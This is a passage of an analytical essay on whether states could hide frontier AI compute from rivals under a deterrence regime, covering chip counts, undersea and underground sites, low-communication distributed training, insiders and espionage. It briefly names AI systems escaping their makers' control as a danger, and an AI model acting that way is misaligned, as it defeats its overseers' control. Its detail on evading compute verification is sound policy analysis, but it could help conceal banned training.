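Counting chips gives a second estimate of how much compute a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and had identified the sites of about 3 million, or 15%. Most of the other 17 million were not deliberately hidden. Epoch had looked only for sites large enough to confirm from public sources, so it would have missed chips in a cloud provider's ordinary buildings.

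The 15% figure is also out of date. Epoch AI now covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of computing equipment. The five sites with the most compute hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the chips located in the earlier count, even allowing for the slightly different units. The world's stock of chips has also grown, so the share that Epoch can locate today is unclear.

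Epoch identified the chips' owners more often than their addresses, tracing 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole, while 3.36 million belonged to a mix of small known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too. That would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

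In some respects, the bound is far too high. A million H100-equivalents in one place would draw roughly a gigawatt, too much for the site to pass as a warehouse. To stay hidden, the chips would have to be spread across many smaller buildings, and the state would then have to make them work together. A single government is also very unlikely to hold all the world's unaccounted-for chips.

In another respect the bound may be too low, because a government could order a company to hand over part of its computing capacity for secret work. Every chip would still have a known owner and the totals would still add up, but outsiders would not know how many chips were working on the secret project. Chip accounting would miss this diversion because it only puts an upper limit on how many chips could exist outside the known economy.

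Some chips have no clear owner because someone deliberately hid who owns them. American prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of using a pass-through company to divert $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of a server, $2.5 billion would buy about 60,000 chips, enough for several sites near the satellite limit. But smugglers also supply ordinary companies that export controls have cut off from the best hardware, so a smuggled chip is weak evidence of a secret state project.

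Outsiders have a poor grasp of China's total compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the United States secretly maintains a credible estimate, which suggests little confidence in the public ones. It also warns that H100-equivalents compare chips by peak speed and leave out memory and software, which can make a nominally fast chip much less useful. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), co-written by a company that sells intelligence, reports a national goal of 105 exaFLOP/s (billion billion operations per second) by 2025. That would be about 106,000 H100s if Beijing counts operations the same way, or less than a tenth of the 1.12 million chips in Epoch's data. With a better total, Washington would know how much China could divert in principle, but not whether it had diverted anything.

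### Underground and under the sea

Hendrycks and Khoja argued that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to move easily underground. This is probably right for the biggest sites. An Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, tops Epoch AI's list by power at 1,037 MW, about what the city of San Diego uses. An underground copy would have to bring in that much electricity and remove nearly as much heat around the clock. Burying a site this large would do more to protect it from missiles than to hide it, because a satellite would probably still pick up the power lines, the cooling plant and the months of excavation.

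The argument is much weaker for smaller sites. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about a hundredth of the heat and would fit in a modest basement, so neither its size nor its heat rules out putting it underground.

Sites of around 100,000 H100-equivalents are the hard case. The best evidence on them comes from *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), which examines whether a state could train a frontier model in sealed pods under the sea. The paper estimates that 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 pods. Existing submarine cables carry more power than that, and cold water would cool the pods, so heat alone would not stop a state from hiding a large cluster.

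Repairs are a much bigger obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many common faults need a technician to replug or clean a part by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod on the seabed.

Microsoft's experiment off Orkney is weaker evidence than it seems that a large AI cluster could run reliably on the seabed. The company left a capsule of 864 servers there from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But the capsule contained no GPUs (the type of chip used for AI training) and drew 240 kilowatts, less than a six-hundredth of what a frontier cluster would need. Keeping out oxygen and damp also would not by itself reduce failures of the optical links between chips, which Teague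 and colleagues consider arguably the worst reliability problem in large runs.

An observer's best chance would come early, as it did at Ajman. The world has around 60 cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 of which can lay power cables large enough, and the yards that can build large pressure vessels are few and well known. Once the pods were running, the warming of the sea surface would usually be hard to distinguish from natural variation. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of electrical equipment from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but they would probably have to be inside the rival's territorial waters. Offshore wind farms and ships' generators also make a similar sound.

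Teague and colleagues judge that a large cluster would be easier to hide underground, and easier still in an ordinary-looking industrial building. They base this on comparison and did not study either option in the same depth. Technicians can reach the equipment in a mine or a warehouse, and the building work attracts less attention than a fleet of specialised ships. If they are right, the fact that the largest sites cannot go underground is only limited reassurance, because a state that wanted secrecy would build something smaller.

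Underground sites can also attract suspicion that the evidence does not support. Joe Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a huge military complex in Beijing, probably a hardened command centre, could also conceal an AI data centre. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, says that his preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He adds that a government with a covert programme would try to conceal the evidence. That is surely true, but it means that finding nothing does not weaken the suspicion, and the same reasoning would apply to almost any large underground site that the Chinese army builds.

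### What 10,000 chips could do in a year

Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100s, about the number at which satellite detection starts to be doubtful, and trains a model on them for a year. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Real training runs fall well short of this because chips wait for data and for one another, so assume the chips average 40% of their peak. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds.

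10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP

*AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario, puts the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hidden site could therefore complete a training run about six times as large if it spent the whole year on that run and did no experiments.

Whether that counts as dangerous depends on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed treaties that would prohibit training runs above a fixed size. The strictest sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵, and two at 10²⁷. The hidden site would pass 10²⁴ in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would take eight years to reach 10²⁷. People who want to restrain AI thus disagree by a factor of a thousand about the limit, and a barely detectable site can seriously violate some of their proposals without violating others.

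The hidden run is far smaller than what rivals can do in the open. According to Epoch AI, xAI's successor site in Memphis, Colossus 2, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At the same 40% utilization, it could match the hidden site's year of work in just over three days. No country has yet concentrated its resources on one project. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a unified American effort could carry out a training run of around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is 2,400 times the size of the hidden run.

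### Could so small a project matter?

The most detailed public estimate of how much compute a state could hide comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* estimates how much compute one side could keep back and how far that side would get with it. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire an estimated 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. This estimate assumes that both the diversion and the American enforcement are competent.

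One branch of the scenario follows such a project, which has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. By the start of 2029, the world has about 200 million, and roughly half of them are used for AI research and development, about 200 times as many as the covert project has. Because the authors regard compute as a main driver of progress, they expect the project to advance very slowly. It would also struggle to catch up. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory could not make frontier chips today, so a hidden project has to rely on the chips it diverted at the start while its rivals keep buying newer ones.

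The ratio of open to hidden chips is more persuasive than any forecast of what the covert project would achieve. According to the scenario, its own team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain. But even if hidden compute were ten times the estimate, the open side would still have 20 times as many chips.

A bigger weakness, at least for MAIM, is the assumption that the open projects keep using their compute. In a discussion of the scenario, one participant said that a covert project with 100,000 chips would give a state little strategic advantage while everyone else has vast data centres, but might give it a large one if states had dismantled the chip industry. The same applies to restraint enforced by sabotage. If the threat of attack keeps every visible laboratory from starting an intelligence recursion, a hidden laboratory that starts one has no competitor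 at that stage, however few chips it has. MAIM is less exposed to this problem than a ban would be, because ordinary development continues and the open laboratories would still have data centres to compete with, provided they discovered the hidden project in time.

A hidden project could also skip most of the training by stealing the weights of a rival's best model. The state would then need its secret chips mainly to run copies of the model and improve on it. A reader of the scenario assumed that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the peak speed of one H100. On that assumption, 10,000 hidden chips could run the equivalent of 10,000 researchers working at human speed. The recursion that Hendrycks and his co-authors imagined, with 10,000 copies each thinking 100 times faster than a person, would need about a million chips.

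The brain figure is little better than a guess, and present AI models do not work like brains, so the result is unreliable. It does suggest that a site of 10,000 chips is too small to run the recursion that "Superintelligence Strategy" describes, but large enough to run the equivalent of a sizeable research institute. The danger would rise steeply somewhere between 10,000 chips and the million that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot account for.

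### When the same result takes fewer chips

All of these comparisons hold for present methods. Koopmanschap and Barten say that better algorithms and better hardware will make hidden capacity harder to find. Better hardware fits the same compute into a smaller building with a smaller power supply, but so far it has made little difference. Judging by the largest sites in Epoch's list, 10 MW of equipment now supports about 8,000 to 12,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 10,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten assumed.

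Better algorithms could move the limit much further. Suppose, purely for illustration, that building a dangerous system today would take a million H100-equivalents running for a year. The table shows how soon fewer chips would be enough for the same work, at three possible rates of algorithmic improvement.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Down to 100,000 chips | Down to 10,000 chips | Down to 1,000 chips |
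|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

A state would find it difficult to hide a project that uses 100,000 chips. An observer would need luck or good information to find one that uses 10,000, and a building with 1,000 would look like a hospital or a supermarket. Even at the slowest of these rates, a project that needs a gigawatt site today would, in under seven years, need a site so small that satellites could barely detect it.

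Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about whether such gains would help a small project. One thought researchers would likely discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to succeed without massive compute. Neither offered data. The evidence Scher cites on small experiments gives both views some support. A secret laboratory might well discover a good method but still lack the chips to make it work at scale.

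More efficient algorithms would not let the hidden project catch up if its rivals had them too, because a laboratory with 200 times as many chips would stay far ahead. That lead matters a great deal to a state that fears losing a race, but it offers hardly any protection against a system that can escape its makers' control or design a devastating weapon, because such a system is dangerous even when a rival has a better one.

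The scenario raises this concern too. In it, algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not, so it proposes that the world advance AI mainly by adding chips while governments hold back algorithmic research. Events in 2026 have gone the other way, since the acceleration METR found at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. If open laboratories keep speeding up their research this way, each new method they publish or fail to protect will reduce the number of chips a hidden project needs.

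## How training across many sites changes what can be seen

A state that hides its chips by spreading them over many small buildings still has to train a single model across all of them, which engineers call distributed training. Until a few years ago, this worked poorly without a very fast dedicated network, because the chips exchange an enormous amount of data during training.

### Why chips usually sit close together

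Chips adjust a model's weights in steps, each based on a batch of examples. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and take a share of the batch. To keep the copies identical, the groups average their proposed changes, or gradients, before any group begins the next step.

A frontier model is also too large for one chip, so engineers divide its layers, and even single calculations, among many chips that exchange intermediate results within each step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips that update each other several times a second. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the links at hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server and tens of gigabytes between servers, with delays of a few millionths of a second. Internet connections carry perhaps a thousandth as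 much data as the links between servers, with delays of hundredths or tenths of a second. Because the chips must wait for each other's results, one slow link delays all of them.

For a model with 100 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, one full set of changes takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it between two sites over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes about 27 minutes. If each training step takes ten seconds of computing, the chips would wait about 27 minutes after every step, and a run that takes 100 days in one building would take 44 years.

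If the sites exchange changes only once every 500 steps, they train for 83 minutes and then spend 27 minutes on the exchange. This adds about a third to the training time, even if no training happens while they wait. With many sites, the usual way of averaging the changes sends up to twice as much data over each link, and the added time approaches two-thirds.

The result depends heavily on how long a step takes. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, consider a model of the same size on three clusters, with 32-bit values and one-second steps. The clusters train for only about eight minutes before each exchange, which takes 1.18 hours. They conclude that training models this large also requires compressing the exchanged data more than tenfold.

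### Training with fewer exchanges

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which many consumer devices improve a shared model without sending their data to one place. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the procedure for M sites that exchange every H steps:

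1. Every site starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H ordinary steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
3. Each site m subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. An "outer" update uses Δ to change the old shared weights, every site copies the result, and the next round begins.

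For example, two sites might start with a weight of 1.00 and end the round with 1.06 and 1.02. A plain average would set the weight to 1.04. DiLoCo treats the average change as a direction and adds some momentum from earlier rounds, so the new value might be 1.05. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this works much better than plain averaging.

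Later versions reduce the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo splits the model into fragments and sends them one after another while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) also lets each site run at its own speed. A central program merges changes from whichever sites have reported, and a site that breaks down rejoins later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, 88% of the cluster's time was productive, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could continue on its surviving chips. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

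Compression helps even more. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in an update, at 14 bits each, and carried the rest over to the next round. That would cut the exchange in the two-site example from 27 minutes to about 22 seconds.

Decoupled DiLoCo, a new training method, would make distributed training harder to recognise by its network traffic. In simulations of training across eight data centres, conventional training needed 198 gigabits per second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 (Douillard, 2026). A flow that small would hardly stand out at a data centre that also serves ordinary customers.

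### What the savings cost

The copies drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Charles and colleagues measured this loss by comparing DiLoCo with conventional training on the same amount of data. With eight copies, DiLoCo's prediction error was 3.9% higher for a model with 35 million weights, but 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model did very slightly better than it did with conventional training. DiLoCo also beat conventional training in test runs with models of 4 and 10 billion weights.

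Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the same data to estimate that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the compute. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 copies gives a sixfold loss, but this is only a rough guide because 10,000 is more than a thousand times the number of copies in the experiments. The averaging seems to do less harm with larger models and more harm with more sites, and nobody has published a test of both together at frontier scale.

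### The largest runs so far

Early experiments trained small models. DiLoCo's inventors trained models with up to 400 million weights, and *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reached 1.1 billion. Its four groups of chips, on different continents, worked separately for about 67 minutes between exchanges. The table compares three larger runs over the internet. The figures for the first two come from Lidin and colleagues, and the figures for Pluralis-8B come from Avraham and colleagues. A token is a word or part of a word, and the total compute is roughly six operations per weight per token.

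| Run | Weights | Training data | Compute | Participants | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | Chips busy 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Up to 20 groups, each with at least 8 B200s | Chips busy 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion tokens | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer chips | 63% as much training per unit of compute as an H100 cluster |

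The last column mixes two measures. Covenant's 94.5% is the share of time the chips spent training, with 20 minutes of training followed by a 70-second exchange. It leaves out any loss in how much the model learned. The Pluralis figure compares the data processed per unit of available compute with what a normal cluster would process. This is a stricter test of the hardware, and the run achieved that figure while contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times.

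Lidin and colleagues call Covenant the largest collaborative run of its kind in both compute and model size. Qi and colleagues had already used their method on a model of 107 billion weights, but over 1-gigabit links between clusters, not with volunteers on the internet. Their work came partly from a subsidiary of China Mobile, the state-owned telephone company. Their paper shows that Chinese researchers have the technique, but published work isn't evidence of a secret programme.

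Covenant's quality is respectable but far from the frontier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 Meta model trained on almost twice as much data. Covenant did worse on several other tests, and the two models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. The training run was small enough that a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could match its compute in about a day and a half.

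Google has run the most relevant test for a large organisation. Douillard reports that the company trained a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed. Links of that speed are often already available between data centres, so a project would not have to lay new cable. In Google's experiments, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training.

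### One company with several giant campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that train across several clusters from communities that train over the internet. A government that spreads a project over many small sites fits neither case, and evidence about one of these three cases often applies poorly to the others.

Companies usually spread a training run across sites to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. About 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre would connect the sites, which would exchange gradients at every step, as in conventional training. Each step would take about five seconds, and the exchange would have to finish within a quarter of a second.

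Distance is a minor obstacle, because light travels the whole network in 24 milliseconds. Data volume is a bigger one, because each link would need to carry 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day training run by at most five days.

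This plan is hypothetical, but companies have taken steps towards it. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, Nvidia tested a 340-billion-weight model on two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and Microsoft is building a network to train across distant regions. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power, because long links can fail and every site needs its own permits and staff.

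Splitting the single 10-gigawatt load across 23 sites would hide very little from an observer. Even the smallest site would be about 30 times larger than the size at which satellite detection becomes doubtful. Chip orders, building work and hiring would all remain visible. There would also be new signs, mainly thousands of kilometres of trenches and cable, and orders for optical switches larger than ordinary customers would need.

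The observer would no longer be able to judge a company's largest possible model by its largest campus. An agency that ranked American companies this way could badly underestimate one with eight linked, medium-sized sites. An agency could also overestimate a company by assuming that it was using its eight sites for one model when each was serving different customers.

Dispersal can also cause a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to protect their projects in ways that look like an escalation, and a suspicious rival could easily see a move from one campus to 23 that way. But if the local utility had refused to supply 10 gigawatts in one place, the company would have built the same network for reasons unrelated to the rival.

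### Volunteers on the internet

A training run on volunteers' chips has almost no physical signature. The chips sit in universities, offices and homes, and most of their owners bought them for something else. Power readings and satellite images are useless for finding such a run, and chip sales records are little more help, since they don't show whether a buyer has joined one.

But these projects are among the easiest to find, because they recruit in public. Pluralis publishes a dashboard and its code. Covenant coordinated its participants through a blockchain, a public ledger from which Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 distinct contributors. Covenant also released its weights, so a foreign agency could download the model and test it.

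Training across many sites would make it harder for observers to find someone responsible. In the Pluralis run, each contributor held only one of seven parts of the model, so an agency that broke into one contributor's computer would find only that part. The designers want to make it impossible for any participant to extract the complete weights. A threat of sabotage needs someone to deter, and hundreds of strangers in different countries are harder to deter than a government. This hardly matters at the present scale, since no state has much to fear from a model with 8 billion weights.

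### A state with many small sites

There is no public evidence that any state has trained a frontier model this way. But a government could supply uniform modern chips, trained staff and reliable links, as a company can, and like the volunteers it would not need a conspicuous building. There would be no large power load, big cooling plant or new substation, and if Google's results hold for larger models, no dedicated fibre either.

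Training across many sites would need at least as many chips as training at one, and probably somewhat more to make up for the losses from averaging. Chip purchases would therefore become a more important sign of a hidden project as buildings became less useful. The project would still need funding, and its sites would still exchange data on a regular schedule, but an outside observer would see only a moderate flow between two data centres, which could have many ordinary explanations.

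More sites also mean more people and more chances of a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency has a 20% chance of discovering any one small site. If the discoveries are independent, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one of ten. The real chance may be lower, because a method that misses one unremarkable building will tend to miss others like it. And after finding one site, the agency would not know whether it had found a small laboratory or a tenth of a large project, unless a supplier or an employee led it to the rest.

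People may therefore be the most valuable source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that inspectors would have to rule out "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as well as hidden data centres. Three of its six layers of verification depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. These need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know of the project and how loyal they are. Only intelligence work might be feasible without the rival's cooperation, so it is the only one of the three that a state could count on under MAIM without an agreement.

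In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that distributed training could weaken rules that rely on detecting large clusters, and recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting to compensate.

A state might not even need to build new data centres. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested whether a training run could use spare chips as they became available, simulating data centres that are less busy at night. In one experiment they quadrupled the number of groups for parts of the run, which then took 62% as long with no clear loss of quality. A rival could know where every data centre involved was and who owned it, and still not know that they were all being used in quiet hours to train the same secret model.

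### Reinforcement learning and inference spread more easily

Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is the hardest part of training to spread across sites. Much of the later training needs far less communication between sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes more chip time than learning from them, and each attempt can run separately.

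The sites that generate attempts receive the latest weights and send back text. At 16 bits each, 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes, while even a very long answer takes up well under a megabyte. The sites can also keep working with weights that are a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for each new version. Epoch AI describes a training run by the company Prime Intellect, called INTELLECT-2, that used more than 800 machines to improve a 32-billion-weight model. The machines that generated attempts used about four times as much compute as those that updated the model. Prime Intellect ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place, so the method has not made central clusters obsolete.

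Inference, the running of a finished model, is even easier to spread across sites than training. Each site needs a copy of the weights and enough chips to run it, and the copies only need to exchange data if their tasks require it. This makes distributed inference look like normal cloud computing to an observer. The largest AI companies already serve customers from many data centres.

Inference is the easiest phase to spread across sites, and it may also be the phase that matters most for MAIM. An intelligence recursion would consist largely of inference, as AI systems read, write code and plan experiments. Copies of these systems could run anywhere the company had chips, so a rival that watched only for a giant pre-training cluster could miss them.

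### How near this is to frontier scale

Frontier-scale training across several sites appears technically feasible now for a company with dedicated fibre, and the main question is whether it is worth the trouble. Volunteers are much further from training at that scale. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed volunteer runs used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, then one of the biggest models. Covenant has narrowed the gap very little, if at all, because frontier runs have presumably grown too.

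Epoch AI found that the compute behind decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because gathering enough chips would be difficult. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model of about GPT-4's size in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has some $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips would have been enough for a frontier run in 2025. Covenant, which also rewarded its contributors through a blockchain, averaged only about two dozen active groups of chips at a time.

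A state would not have to persuade anyone to join. Ten state-run sites with 10,000 H100s each, running for a year at 40% of their peak speed, could perform about 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations. Subtracting a third for the averaging loss leaves around 8 × 10²⁶, somewhat more than the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4. This is far less than an open national project could manage, but several times what any one site could do alone.

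The estimate assumes that results from models of around 10 billion weights carry over to much larger ones. I would not treat that as settled, though the trend in Charles and colleagues' data gives it some support.

If it does carry over, the size of a state's secret training runs is limited by the total number of chips it can obtain or divert without its rivals noticing, rather than by the size of the largest building it can hide. An agency that has focused on finding large buildings would have to put much more effort into tracking chips and people.

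## Secret programmes, deception and the historical record

A state that spreads its AI chips across many ordinary-looking buildings still needs people to buy and install the chips, write the code and approve the spending. Any of these people might reveal the project, and a rival's intelligence service may find it easier to recruit one of them than to pick the right warehouse out of a million.

### How many people have to know

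The credits in published papers give a rough idea of how many people work on a large AI model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Shorter lists of "core contributors" have 85, 222 and 712 names. Each company decided whom to include, so the lists aren't strictly comparable. They also probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres, the suppliers' staff and, for GPT-4, anyone at Microsoft.

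Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 0.2% chance per year of revealing it. With N people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.998ᴺ, which is 92% for a group the size of Gemini's, 44% for one the size of GPT-4's and 10% for a group of 50. The 0.2% is invented, and careful vetting would lower it. But the calculation explains why secret programmes try so hard to limit how many people understand the work, even when they have to employ many more.

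The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Scientists at Los Alamos lived with their families in a closed town, and the project kept its working groups apart. Most of the workers who ran the uranium plants in Tennessee did not know what the product was for. An AI project could divide its work in the same way, since a technician can replace cables in a data centre without learning which model the chips are training. According to the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, by default only a few teams, the company's leadership and its security staff would know for some months that AGI existed.

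Automation would make the group even smaller. Baker and colleagues think that leaders, maintenance staff and people overseeing the AI systems might remain even if AI could replace all the engineers. But in an intelligence recursion, the laboratory would no longer need the engineers, who would be best placed to notice that it had crossed MAIM's red line.

Strict secrecy makes it harder for a project to recruit staff. The AI Frontiers article reports that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers originally come from China, so an American project might be unable to get security clearances for many of the people it wanted. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, predicted that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, replied that most laboratory staff don't need access to a frontier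 model's full weights, so the harshest rules would apply only to small groups. A small sealed team inside an ordinary company is probably more realistic. It would also be harder to detect than a new remote site like Los Alamos, because the company's offices and hiring would look much the same as before.

### What insiders and hackers can reveal

Insiders may know things that satellites can't detect, such as whether AI systems now plan the experiments or where the company keeps its spare copies of the weights. Scher points out that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, so a covert project often leaves written records that can support or contradict a spy's account. Koopmanschap and Barten see whistleblowers as a useful addition to sensors when a state hides a data centre.

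But insiders vary in reliability. Someone in a compartmentalised project may know only one part of it and guess at the rest. A defector who wants asylum or money has a reason to exaggerate, and the rival's security service may have sent him. Agencies may also wait years for a well-placed source.

Cyber espionage can be faster. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, describes the supply chain for American AI infrastructure as highly exposed to espionage. Perrigo reports more of their findings in the TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. National security officials and data centre operators told the Harrises that attackers had stolen intellectual property in an attack on a top American company's AI data centre. A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses,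 one of them reported internally but left open for months, that could let a state steal model weights. OpenAI responded that the claims seemed outdated.

These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and the published version omits the technical details. They fit the wider view, shared by Hendrycks and Khoja, that American laboratories are poorly defended. If that view is right, China may already see much of what happens inside them. The Harrises' sources thought security had improved somewhat over the preceding year.

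### Open and closed societies

In AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that China probably has the easier task. He writes that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models and that their security is "shockingly lax". China's government can watch its own citizens and organisations with far fewer legal restrictions, which makes it harder for a foreign service to recruit sources and keep in touch with them. Leading Chinese companies also have close ties to the state and must assist it on request.

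The number of laboratories makes it harder for both countries to monitor each other's AI work. An agency that has penetrated three American companies and missed the fourth may believe that it understands the whole field. Many laboratories also have several sites, and Arnold doubts that either country's intelligence services can keep track of them all.

Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so anyone can download and test them. Arnold counts this as an American advantage. But such testing covers only the models that companies choose to release, and a state project would have good reason to keep its best model secret.

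MAIM therefore seems to rest on unequal knowledge, because China could probably recognise a dangerous American project sooner than the United States could recognise a Chinese one. American leaders who suspect this will be tempted to close the gap by tightening security at home, which *Superintelligence Strategy* asks states to avoid when it looks like an escalation.

### When watching is also stealing

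Arnold points out that an agency can use the same espionage methods to monitor a rival's progress and to steal the secrets that would let its own side get there first. An intruder who can read a laboratory's test results may also be able to copy its training code or, most valuable of all, its model weights.

The victim cannot easily tell what the intruder wants. Suppose American engineers find Chinese software in a system that manages a training cluster. Its purpose might be to count the chips, steal the weights, or shut down the cooling in a crisis. The Harrises describe a possible attack, with details redacted, that would cost as little as $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. A security team that knows this will remove the software whatever its purpose, and the rival will no longer be able to monitor the project.

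Arnold notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly gave each other some room to spy during the Cold War, though botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalations. He leaves open whether rivals under MAIM would accept each other's spying for the sake of stability. Unlike a satellite photograph of a missile silo, a copied set of model weights gives the thief most of what its rival spent billions to make.

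Theft could also calm a rival, at least for a while. A state that holds a copy of the leading model has less reason to fear being left behind, and it can test the model itself instead of relying on a spy's description. But the thief has joined the race with a model it did not have to develop, and the victim has a strong reason to put its next model somewhere better protected.

### Lies about progress

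Arnold expects states to also spread disinformation, mainly to understate their progress. China might feed the United States false evidence that Chinese models were weaker than they were, to avoid sabotage and gain time. He considers this rational for China but destabilising for MAIM, especially if the United States discovered the deception.

One false report would also make true ones harder to believe. If American analysts expect China to play down its progress, a truthful Chinese statement that no recursion is under way will not reassure them. A weak result from a Chinese laboratory could mean that the laboratory is weak or that it is hiding its best model, so a laboratory with nothing to hide would have no easy way to prove it.

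A state can also exaggerate its capabilities. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a disclosure can be meant to make competitors spend money on defences against a capability they only partly understand. A false claim of an AI breakthrough might have the same effect, but under MAIM it could also provoke a maiming attack.

### Whether to hide strength or show it

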